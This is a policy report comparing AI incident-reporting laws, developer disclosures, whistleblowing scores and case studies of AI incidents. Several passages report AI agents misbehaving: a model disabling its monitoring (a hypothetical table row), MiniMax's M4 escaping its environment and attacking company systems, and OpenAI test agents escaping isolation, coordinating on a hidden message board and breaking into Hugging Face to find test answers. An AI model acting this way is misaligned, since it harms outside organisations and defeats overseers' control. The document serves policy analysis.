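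California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) sets a deadline of 72 hours, which can start as soon as a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does the same. A Californian company might argue that it had not discovered an incident until a long internal investigation ended, but that argument would be much harder to make in New York.

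None of the three states will publish the reports, which are exempt from public-records laws. California must produce an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. These summaries may contain very little, because there are so few frontier developers that almost any useful detail could identify the company.

California also requires large developers to send it summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Members of the public can report incidents too. A developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

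Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face the fine for failing to do so. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about every 53 minutes. Illinois raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations.

### What Washington has asked for

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. An executive order described by Newsday (2026) allows officials to vet the most advanced models for national security risks before release, but developers can decline. In August the White House agreed on a voluntary framework with leading companies. It did not publish the framework, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the companies agreed to tell the government.

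On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

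The accord could improve detection, since an auditor may well find errors that staff have kept quiet about. But an audit is different from a duty to report each incident, and a company can leave a voluntary accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House is considering making the commitments binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

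The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates unfair and deceptive business practices, can instead demand documents. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought records of safety incidents, among other things. A subpoena can uncover incidents that a company would never have volunteered, but it may also make the company's next internal review less frank. If Marlow's engineers thought a regulator might read their account of the 300 duplicate payments, they would probably write it more carefully or have a lawyer write it.

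Congress could override the state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a White House proposal to do so, which had not become law by July 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### Europe's two sets of rules

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires the same of providers whose general-purpose models, on which companies build many different products, carry systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU's rule can apply to developers that California's does not.

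In the EU, a serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious damage to property or the environment. A user's suicide could therefore be reportable there if a chatbot's advice contributed to it. In California, the death would be reportable only if the developer had lost control of the model or if the death was part of a much larger catastrophe.

Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", which is hard to enforce without a fixed deadline. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. Zhang and colleagues list these as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, and up to 15 days for other incidents. The Future of Life Institute adds that signatories must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60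 days of resolving it.

Signatories also have to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases, and give users a clear way to report them. This should help developers detect and report a larger share of incidents. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets Article 55.

Schwab and colleagues count both articles as binding and in force. They also count a provision added by the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act. Under this provision, some providers report directly to the European Commission's AI Office instead of through national authorities. The Omnibus also postponed many requirements for high-risk systems, so for now Article 73 matters less to frontier developers than Article 55 does.

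In Europe, developers largely decide for themselves whether to report near misses. The Code defines near misses, but one reaches the AI Office only if the developer concludes that it has seriously weakened the case for considering the model safe. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", because the developer sees the problem first and decides whether to tell anyone else.

### How the rules differ

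| | China: content | China: networks | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2023 | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Trigger | Unlawful content or misuse | Serious harm to networks or data | Death, injury or catastrophe in specified cases; deception by a model | Same as California | Death or serious harm to health, property, rights or infrastructure |
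| Deadline | "Promptly" | 1 to 4 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | CAC and other authorities | Internet regulators, police or sector authorities | Office of Emergency Services | State agencies; also the attorney general in Illinois | AI Office or national authorities |
| Publication | Not required | Not required | Anonymised yearly summary | Anonymised yearly summary | Not required |
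| Near misses | Not covered | Not covered | Only deception by a model | Only deception by a model | Developer decides |
| Penalty for not reporting | Warnings, orders or suspension of the service | Heavier if serious harm results | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Leniency for reporting | None stated | Possible | None stated | None stated | None stated, but reporting is not an admission of fault |

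The size of the fine affects whether it pays to hide an incident. Suppose that admitting one would cost a company $20 million in lost business, and that being caught hiding it would cost $50 million before any fine. An executive who cared only about money would admit it if the chance of discovery were above 40% (20 ÷ 50). California's maximum fine of $1 million would lower that threshold only to 39% (20 ÷ 51). The EU's maximum, which would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, would lower it to about 6% (20 ÷ 350).

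Leniency can also encourage reporting, by making it less expensive to admit an incident. If a Chinese regulator's promise of lighter treatment halved that cost to $10 million, the threshold would fall from 40% to 20% without any new fine. In this respect, China's cybersecurity measures are closer to Denmark's aviation law than anything in California is. But officials decide whether to grant leniency, so a company can rely on it only if it trusts them.

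Short deadlines can discourage companies from reporting incidents. An engineer who is afraid of her manager might wait two days before admitting a mistake. A Californian company would still have plenty of time to report it. A company with a four-hour deadline would already be late if the regulator counts from the moment she noticed, so reporting the incident would mean admitting to a second offence. Very short deadlines therefore work best in companies where staff already tell their managers about mistakes immediately.

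The same event can also be reportable in one place but not in another. The invented cases below show how the rules seem to apply, though regulators could read them differently.

| Event | China | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot shows thousands of users political content that is illegal in China | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A leak exposes the chats of two million users | Yes, within hours | Not under SB 53, though other laws may apply | Mainly under data protection law |
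| A model secretly disables its monitoring, but engineers notice before any harm occurs | No clear duty | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Only if the developer judges it serious enough |
| An agent escapes its developer's control and someone is badly injured | Unclear, unless it also harms a network | Yes | Yes |

### Twenty other jurisdictions

Most other governments require very little. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea. They left out the United States and China. Of their 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 were operative provisions, which impose or recommend some kind of reporting. The other 78 were confirmed absences, where researchers had completed a search and found nothing.

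The 27 provisions were judged by whether each specifies a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Nineteen state no consequence. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in EU law, and the third applies to courts in Brazil. Outside the EU, no law in force requires developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

South Korea's 2025 Framework Act imposes binding obligations on developers that use more than a certain amount of computing power, but it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The country's only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for banks and other financial companies, which ask them to report at once when an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has occurred or may occur. The guidelines cover near misses better than the EU's Code does, but they apply to only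 one industry. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on a draft rule for powerful models, which may change what developers have to report.

Japan's two provisions require public bodies and their suppliers to report incidents involving AI that the government buys. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". If that's right, a count of binding laws understates the pressure on Japanese developers to report. The same voluntary guideline could then produce many more reports in Tokyo than in San Francisco, so the effect of a rule may depend on culture.

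India plans a national AI incident database in which reports carry no threat of penalty, and an Indian committee on AI in finance has recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage companies to report. Both deliberately separate reporting from punishment, much like aviation's just culture, but neither yet binds AI developers.

Eight jurisdictions have no reporting provision: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. They share no obvious cultural trait that the other twelve lack. Japan doesn't fit a cultural explanation well either, because it scores high on uncertainty avoidance but has no binding rule that requires developers to report serious incidents.

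### Protection for employees who speak up

All these duties depend on someone inside the company telling the people who file the reports. California protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53.

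Large developers also have to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Every month, they must tell an employee who files a report what the investigation has found and what the company has done. They must also show the reports to directors and officers every quarter, but a director or officer accused in a report doesn't see it. The monthly updates could reassure employees who doubt that speaking up changes anything.

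In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she was dismissed and shows that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The Illinois General Assembly copied much of California's whistleblower chapter, but left out this rule about proof and stated that its act gives nobody a right to sue. Illinois employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law to sue. None of the section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions whistleblowers.

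European protection is broader in most respects. A 2019 EU directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and it requires the employer to justify any retaliation. It also protects people who go public if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. SB 53 does not protect people who talk to a journalist in these cases. But the directive applies to breaches of EU law, while SB 53 also protects reports of a grave danger that may be legal.

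China has no general whistleblower law like the EU's directive. Under its Cybersecurity Law, anyone may report threats to network security to the authorities, who must keep the informant's identity confidential and protect her lawful rights. An employee who goes to the press has no comparable protection. The law therefore steers employees, like companies, towards reporting to the state.

These laws mostly protect people who report a danger or someone else's wrongdoing. Unlike Denmark's aviation law, they don't guarantee that an employee can safely admit her own honest mistake. If Marlow's engineer worked at a frontier developer and reported that she had loosened the permission setting, the company might still be free to discipline her for loosening it. She might not be a covered employee, since her job was to build the product. Companies can protect people who admit mistakes through their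 own policies, but none of the AI laws described here requires them to.

### Why law confounds comparisons of culture

Two hypothetical AI companies in different countries each detect 100 safety problems a year. Staff and lawyers are equally open at both companies, which each report 90% of the problems the law covers and 10% of the rest. The law covers 5 of the 100 problems in the first country and 40 in the second.

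| | Required reports | Voluntary reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 | 14 |
| Second company | 0.9 × 40 = 36 | 0.1 × 60 = 6 | 42 |

The second company reports three times as much, although its people are no more willing to admit mistakes. If the required reports are confidential, the public sees only the voluntary ones, so the first company looks more open. To measure willingness, a researcher has to calculate separate reporting rates for problems the law covers and problems it doesn't. In this example, the rates are 90% and 10% at both companies. Outsiders can't calculate these rates for real developers because they don't know how many problems each company detected.

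Even with perfect data, whether a researcher should adjust for law depends on where the laws came from. If a country's culture produced its laws, law is one way culture affects reporting, and adjusting for it would understate culture's importance. If the laws arose for other reasons, not adjusting for them would overstate culture's importance.

There is good evidence that AI laws often spread by imitation. New York repealed its first version of the RAISE Act and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled on both. An expert consulted by Schwab and colleagues said that Chile's draft law closely follows the EU's, although Chile and the EU differ culturally. This suggests that many details of an AI law, such as how it defines an incident, depend on which law the legislators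 imitated. Imitation doesn't explain why only some governments want to control political content, which has more to do with their political systems.

Any company that sells a model with systemic risk in the EU has the same reporting duty under Article 55, whether it comes from California, China or France, so developers from different countries can be compared under the same law. If American developers reported many more incidents than Chinese ones, after allowing for how much Europeans use their models, EU law could not explain the difference. Laws at home might still matter, since a Chinese company could fear its own government's reaction to a report sent to Brussels. The AI Office is best placed to make this comparison because it receives the reports and the public does not.

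## What AI developers publish about their safety tests and reporting policies

Regulators rarely publish the reports they receive, so outsiders comparing AI developers have to rely on what the companies choose to publish, such as safety test results, plans for handling dangerous models and rules for staff who raise concerns. Researchers have counted or graded these documents, which gives some evidence about AI developers themselves rather than airlines or hospitals. But these audits measure public disclosure, and a written policy is only weak evidence of what people do after an error.

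### Safety results for 31 of 857 Chinese models

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study that Reuters had reported. In the study, the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

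SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to the specific model for 31 of the releases (3.6%). Only nine of these results (1.1% of releases) were available by launch, and the other 22 came out afterward. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some safety information, but no result for the specific model.

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release, because developers often publish one model in many sizes and versions. Suppose a company releases 10 flagship models, each with nine smaller variants, and publishes safety results for five of the flagships. It has then published results for half of its flagships but 5% of its 100 releases. The count also covers almost six years, so a single total can't show whether the companies have recently become more open.

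SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese companies, so its figure cannot show that they publish less than American or European ones. A comparison would require the same count, with the same definition of a release, for companies such as Google, Meta and the French developer Mistral.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a rougher comparison. A panel of experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. One set of grades covers how companies assess the risks of their flagship models, including whether they test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Mistral failed, as did all three Chinese companies in the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Chinese developers seem to publish less than the American leaders, but so does Mistral.

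A company may also test a model and keep the results private. Chinese law requires a security assessment before many AI services can launch, so some testing must take place. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes one set of tests by CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government. In July 2025, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", but anonymised most of the results. SemiAnalysis counted only results it could match to a specific model, so anonymous results would not have raised its total. They are also little use to someone choosing between models.

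Governments can also publish test results that a company has not. Z.ai reported no results on how well its GLM-5.2 model resists hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, tested this with attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. Outsiders can run such tests more easily when a developer releases its models' weights, as Z.ai often does, so the public may learn about a fault in an open-weight model even if its developer doesn't report it.

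### Whistleblowing policies at nine companies

The Future of Life Institute also scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It sorted the items into five groups and averaged the group scores.

| | Reporting channels | Protection from retaliation | Investigations | Checks on the system | AI safety topics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
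| Google | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The order of the top three means little, because some published averages don't quite match the scores for individual items, and recalculating them puts Google, at 5.8, slightly ahead of Anthropic. Recalculating also lowers Mistral's score to 0.1.

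The leading companies have different strengths. OpenAI earned full marks for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days and to tell the employee what is happening within three months, while Anthropic earned no marks for either. Such promises probably matter most to employees who think speaking up is pointless. Anthropic earned full marks for a system that lets investigators exchange messages with people who report anonymously. Google did best at protecting staff who go to the media after other channels have failed.

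No company scored any points for measuring whether its whistleblowing system works, such as by tracking how many reports it receives or how often people suffer retaliation. The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies in other industries that are open about their internal whistleblowing systems, and says that such companies' disclosures include annual statistics.

In its notes on good practice, the institute also says a company should run at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". Such a survey would come close to measuring culture directly, but the institute cited none for any of the nine companies. If several developers in different countries published surveys with the same wording, researchers could compare the developers much as van Dyck and colleagues compared Dutch firms.

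The scores measure protection for whistleblowers, not a just culture. None of the 29 items is about whether an engineer can safely admit her own mistake, as when Marlow's engineer loosened the permission setting. One item covers "honest mistakes", but it refers to employees who report a danger in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

A good policy does not guarantee that staff who speak out are treated well. Reviewers judged that the way OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had dealt with such staff was not consistent with the companies' policies.

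### Differences between countries and within them

The American companies average about 4.5, the Chinese companies average about 0.2, and Mistral scored 0.5. All five American companies scored higher than the other four. If the scores were unrelated to nationality, the chance of this would be 1 in 126, so the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. It also fits the cultural theory's prediction that American companies would disclose the most to the public.

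But the American scores run from 1.0 to 5.7, a range slightly larger than the gap between the American and Chinese averages. xAI's score is much closer to Alibaba's than to Meta's. Staff at xAI and Meta work under the same federal law and live in the same national culture, so neither the law nor the culture can explain why xAI scored so much lower than Meta.

Mistral's policy also fits a cultural explanation poorly, because it scores 0.5, the same as Alibaba's. On Hofstede's scores, France is far more individualist than China and has lower power distance, which should make French staff more willing to take a concern to outsiders. If so, Mistral's policy should score clearly higher than the Chinese ones. However, one company is a very small sample of French culture.

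The companies divide by product type as clearly as by nationality. Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai all release open-weight models, while the American companies mostly keep their flagship models closed. Those four also follow the market more than they lead it, and they may have fewer lawyers and policy staff to write safety documents and fewer journalists asking to see them. Nine companies are too few to separate these influences statistically.

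American law probably explains some of the American lead. OpenAI updated its policy in January 2026, when the internal reporting rules in California's SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic updated its own in February. Meta told the institute that it was preparing a procedure for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is the law's wording. The law cannot be the only reason, because OpenAI had already published a version of its policy in 2024. xAI still had no public policy in June 2026, although the law did not require it to publish one.

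### What a score of zero means

A company gets zero on an item if the institute has no information about it. Roughly speaking,

**score = share of items documented × average quality of the documented items**

Two companies with identical policies, each worth 6 out of 10 on every item, can score differently if one publishes less of its policy. A company that publishes the whole policy scores 6.0, while one that publishes a summary covering a tenth of the items scores 0.6, although employees at both have the same protection.

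This matters most for the companies at the bottom of the table. xAI scored above zero on only eight of the 29 items, and its average on those eight was 5.1. It would be level with the American leaders if its protections were equally good on the other 21, but they probably aren't, because a company is more likely to mention the protections it has than those it lacks. The table reports scores to one decimal place, but xAI's true score could be anywhere between about 1 and 5.

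Answers to the institute's survey also count, so a company can score well without publishing its policy. Google has no public whistleblowing policy but scored higher than OpenAI, which publishes its own. Google had answered the whistleblowing questions in an earlier survey and ticked "no changes" in 2026. Meta shares its main policy only internally. Z.ai returned the survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions, and scored zero. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply.

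The scores therefore partly measure companies' willingness to answer a questionnaire from a foreign nonprofit. That willingness is a form of openness, but it depends more on a company's communications department than on whether its engineers admit mistakes, and it can change quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, used evidence up to 8 November 2025. xAI answered the questionnaire for that edition but did not in 2026, for the first time since the index began. Its whistleblowing score still rests mostly on the older answers. If the institute had discarded them, that score would have been close to zero without any change in how xAI treats its staff.

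The institute based its items on an international standard for whistleblowing systems, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's directive on whistleblowers. These assume that a company writes its own policy and discloses it. The index gives no credit for protection that employees get directly from the law. Mistral scored almost nothing, even though its staff in France have had fairly broad protection under the EU directive. Chinese law offers less protection, so a missing company policy is a more serious gap for employees in China.

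### Plans for dangerous models

Many frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will find and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that other companies already use. They could improve most in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20%, but a company that combined its peers' best practices would score 75%.

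Some of the companies' weakest scores were in areas that affect whether they would notice an error or hear about it. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already thought of, which should lower the share of problems they detect. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, whose job is to find what others have missed or kept quiet. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero.

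Anthropic scored 75% on that last item, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, each scored 25%. G42 scored higher than most of the 12 companies, even though the Arab countries' power distance score is twice that of the United States. This single item covers an executive's job description, so it shows only that a company from a deferential society can write down the same kind of safeguard as an American one.

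Companies can also copy each other's wording, so companies with similar documents may behave very differently. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment appeared in the text, and they acknowledge that a written commitment may not reflect actual practice. Many commitments were vague. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, which makes it hard to show later that they broke a promise.

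Competition seems to influence these promises more than nationality does. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. Competition between developers intensified between the two versions of these documents, while American culture did not change.

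### The objection that the standards are Western

A Chinese developer could fairly object that these audits judge it by Western standards. They reward companies that publish detailed policies and regulate themselves, as American companies often do. In China, the government sets many of the rules, and a company may show that it is responsible by following them and reporting to officials. Such a company might have good safety practices that it does not describe on its website.

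To help deal with this problem, the institute explained the relevant Chinese rules to the reviewers for each topic, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. But the reviewers still had views about what a responsible company should do. They criticised Chinese developers for leaving long-term safety to government guidance and called this "complete passivity". A Chinese executive might describe the same behaviour as respecting the authorities' role.

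If the objection is right, Chinese companies should do better on grades that depend less on their own documents. The institute's "current harms" grades rely largely on outside researchers' safety tests of the models and on publicly reported incidents. In the averages below, an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

| | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
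| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

American companies lead Chinese companies most on risk assessment, where reviewers depended on what companies disclosed about their tests, and barely lead on current harms. This supports the objection, because if Chinese companies were simply careless about safety, they should have done badly on current harms too.

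This evidence is imperfect because the current harms grade also covers topics such as watermarks, privacy and military use. It also depends on a few companies. xAI failed this part, and the American average would be about 1.9 without it. DeepSeek did noticeably worse than Alibaba and Z.ai.

Z.ai's survey answers also suggest that a company can have practices it doesn't publicise. The institute found no public plan for how Z.ai monitors its models when its own staff use them. But Z.ai said in the survey that it logs all internal use, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and watches for suspicious outputs as they appear. It also said it had held an emergency drill in the past year and had a 24-hour arrangement for contacting government agencies. Nobody outside the companies has checked these answers or most of those from American companies.

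The objection is less convincing as a defence of Chinese companies' public silence. "Information sharing" measures what outsiders can find out, and a company that tells only its regulator shares less with the public, who can't use a private report to judge whether a model is safe. Mistral's results also weaken the objection, because a standard that simply favoured Western companies should not have put a French one last.

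These audits suggest that Chinese developers publish less than most American ones, but they do not establish that Chinese models are much less safe or that Chinese developers' engineers hide more errors from their managers.

Openness also varies by topic within the same company, so a single openness score for a company or country would hide these differences. xAI publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that guide its chatbot, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not. xAI began doing so after two incidents in 2025 in which someone changed the prompts without permission. But xAI published no papers on technical AI safety between 2023 and May 2026, while Alibaba published four.

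### Reports of misuse

American developers regularly report that criminals and foreign governments have misused their models. The Future of Life Institute lists nine such reports by OpenAI between February 2024 and February 2026, although two of the entries seem to be the same report. They describe attempts to write malware, deceive people online and interfere in elections, and include the number of accounts OpenAI banned. Anthropic published three in 2025, including one on what the company called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign run largely by AI. Google published one in January 2025 on attempts to misuse its Gemini models.

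Other companies can use these reports to look for the same tricks. But the reports are weak evidence that a company admits its own errors, because they describe someone else's wrongdoing and present the developer as the one who caught it. Misuse by a hostile government is usually less embarrassing than a fault that the company's own engineers introduced. In terms of the earlier inequality, the company loses little by admitting such misuse, and a report may even improve its reputation.

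Some misuse reports reveal a weakness in a company's safeguards, because the attacker must have got past them for a while. A company would be more open if it also explained why the safeguards failed, who noticed and how long it took. OpenAI had published a good deal about misuse by June 2026. But it told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if tests showed that a model exceeded its own limit for unacceptable risk. Google said only that it would "aim to" share information with governments in a similar situation.

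The institute listed no comparable misuse reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Culture could be a reason, but so could the type of product, since developers can't monitor open-weight models that run on other people's computers. But companies with open-weight models often run their own apps as well, and they could report misuse of those.

American companies also share some of this information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange warnings about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the group said that members had exchanged such warnings, but not which companies had shared what. Public documents therefore omit some of what American companies tell each other, just as they omit what Chinese companies tell their regulators.

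### New disclosures from Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis stopped counting in mid-September 2026, and the institute stopped in June. Several Chinese companies have since disclosed more. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse.

MiniMax disclosed that, during testing and training, its M4 model had shown the ability to break out of its restricted environment, gain greater control of outside computers and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). The company then strengthened its internal security, restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and offered those abilities only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions.

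The finding was a test result if MiniMax had instructed M4 to attempt these attacks, and a near miss if the model attacked the company's systems without such instructions and caused no harm. In either case, MiniMax announced it even though no binding Chinese rule clearly required the company to tell the public and the finding implied that its defences had been too weak. This announcement would be unexpected if concern for face made Chinese companies hide embarrassing technical problems.

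A less flattering explanation is that the announcement was also good advertising. MiniMax said that M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken, and had found many serious flaws in widely used software. A company that wants customers to believe its model is powerful has a reason to describe how dangerous it is, and American developers have the same incentive. Admitting that a routine engineering mistake had exposed customers' data would be better evidence of openness, because it would not make the product look impressive.

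DeepSeek published a policy on "systemic risk" in early December 2026. It describes how the company will assess and reduce threats from increasingly powerful models and sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the most advanced ones. In June the institute had found no safety framework from DeepSeek. The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", so DeepSeek may have had European regulators in mind, but the phrase is common enough that this could be a coincidence.

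Ma wrote about both companies for the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, and presented their actions as signs of responsibility. A Chinese company takes less of a risk in discussing its models' dangers when officials seem to welcome it. The announcements therefore show what companies will publish when political conditions are favourable, but not how the same companies would handle a failure that embarrassed the government, such as a chatbot that spread banned political content.

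These changes happened too quickly for national values to have caused them. Official encouragement may have contributed, and so may foreign criticism, since Moonshot's release came about two weeks after Reuters reported the SemiAnalysis count. The models also became more capable. A developer whose model can barely hack has little to report about hacking, so Chinese companies may have published few dangerous results partly because their models were weaker. If that is the main reason, their disclosures should keep increasing as their models catch up, even if nothing else changes in China.

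## How particular AI incidents became public

Real failures show what a developer does afterwards, not just what it promises in company documents. Eight incidents from 2025 and 2026 left enough of a public record to trace who noticed the problem and who told the public. Four happened at American developers, three at Chinese ones and one at Mistral in France.

### Two weeks in July 2026

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could hack. The agents got out of their isolated test environments, left messages for one another on an improvised message board, and then broke into Hugging Face's servers while looking for answers to the test. Nine days after OpenAI admitted this, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents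 of its own.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after the agents cause an outage |
| 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and it connects them to the break-in |
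| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own test records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and tries to reach the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account |

OpenAI went public one day after it connected its agents to the break-in, about eight weeks after its staff had seen the first signs. The full account followed five weeks later.

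OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board. Their team rebuilt the affected software, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had made a new board and broken into Hugging Face. This happened at an American company, where, according to the cultural theory, bad news should reach superiors most easily. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid the problem. The people who could have stopped the tests apparently did not know what those who had seen the board knew.

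Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by AI agents, advised users to replace their access tokens, and said the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. A victim has less to hide than whoever caused the harm, and it often has to warn its customers. The public description probably helped OpenAI recognise its own agents four days later.

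Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details than OpenAI had given in its first announcement. It also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency". Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

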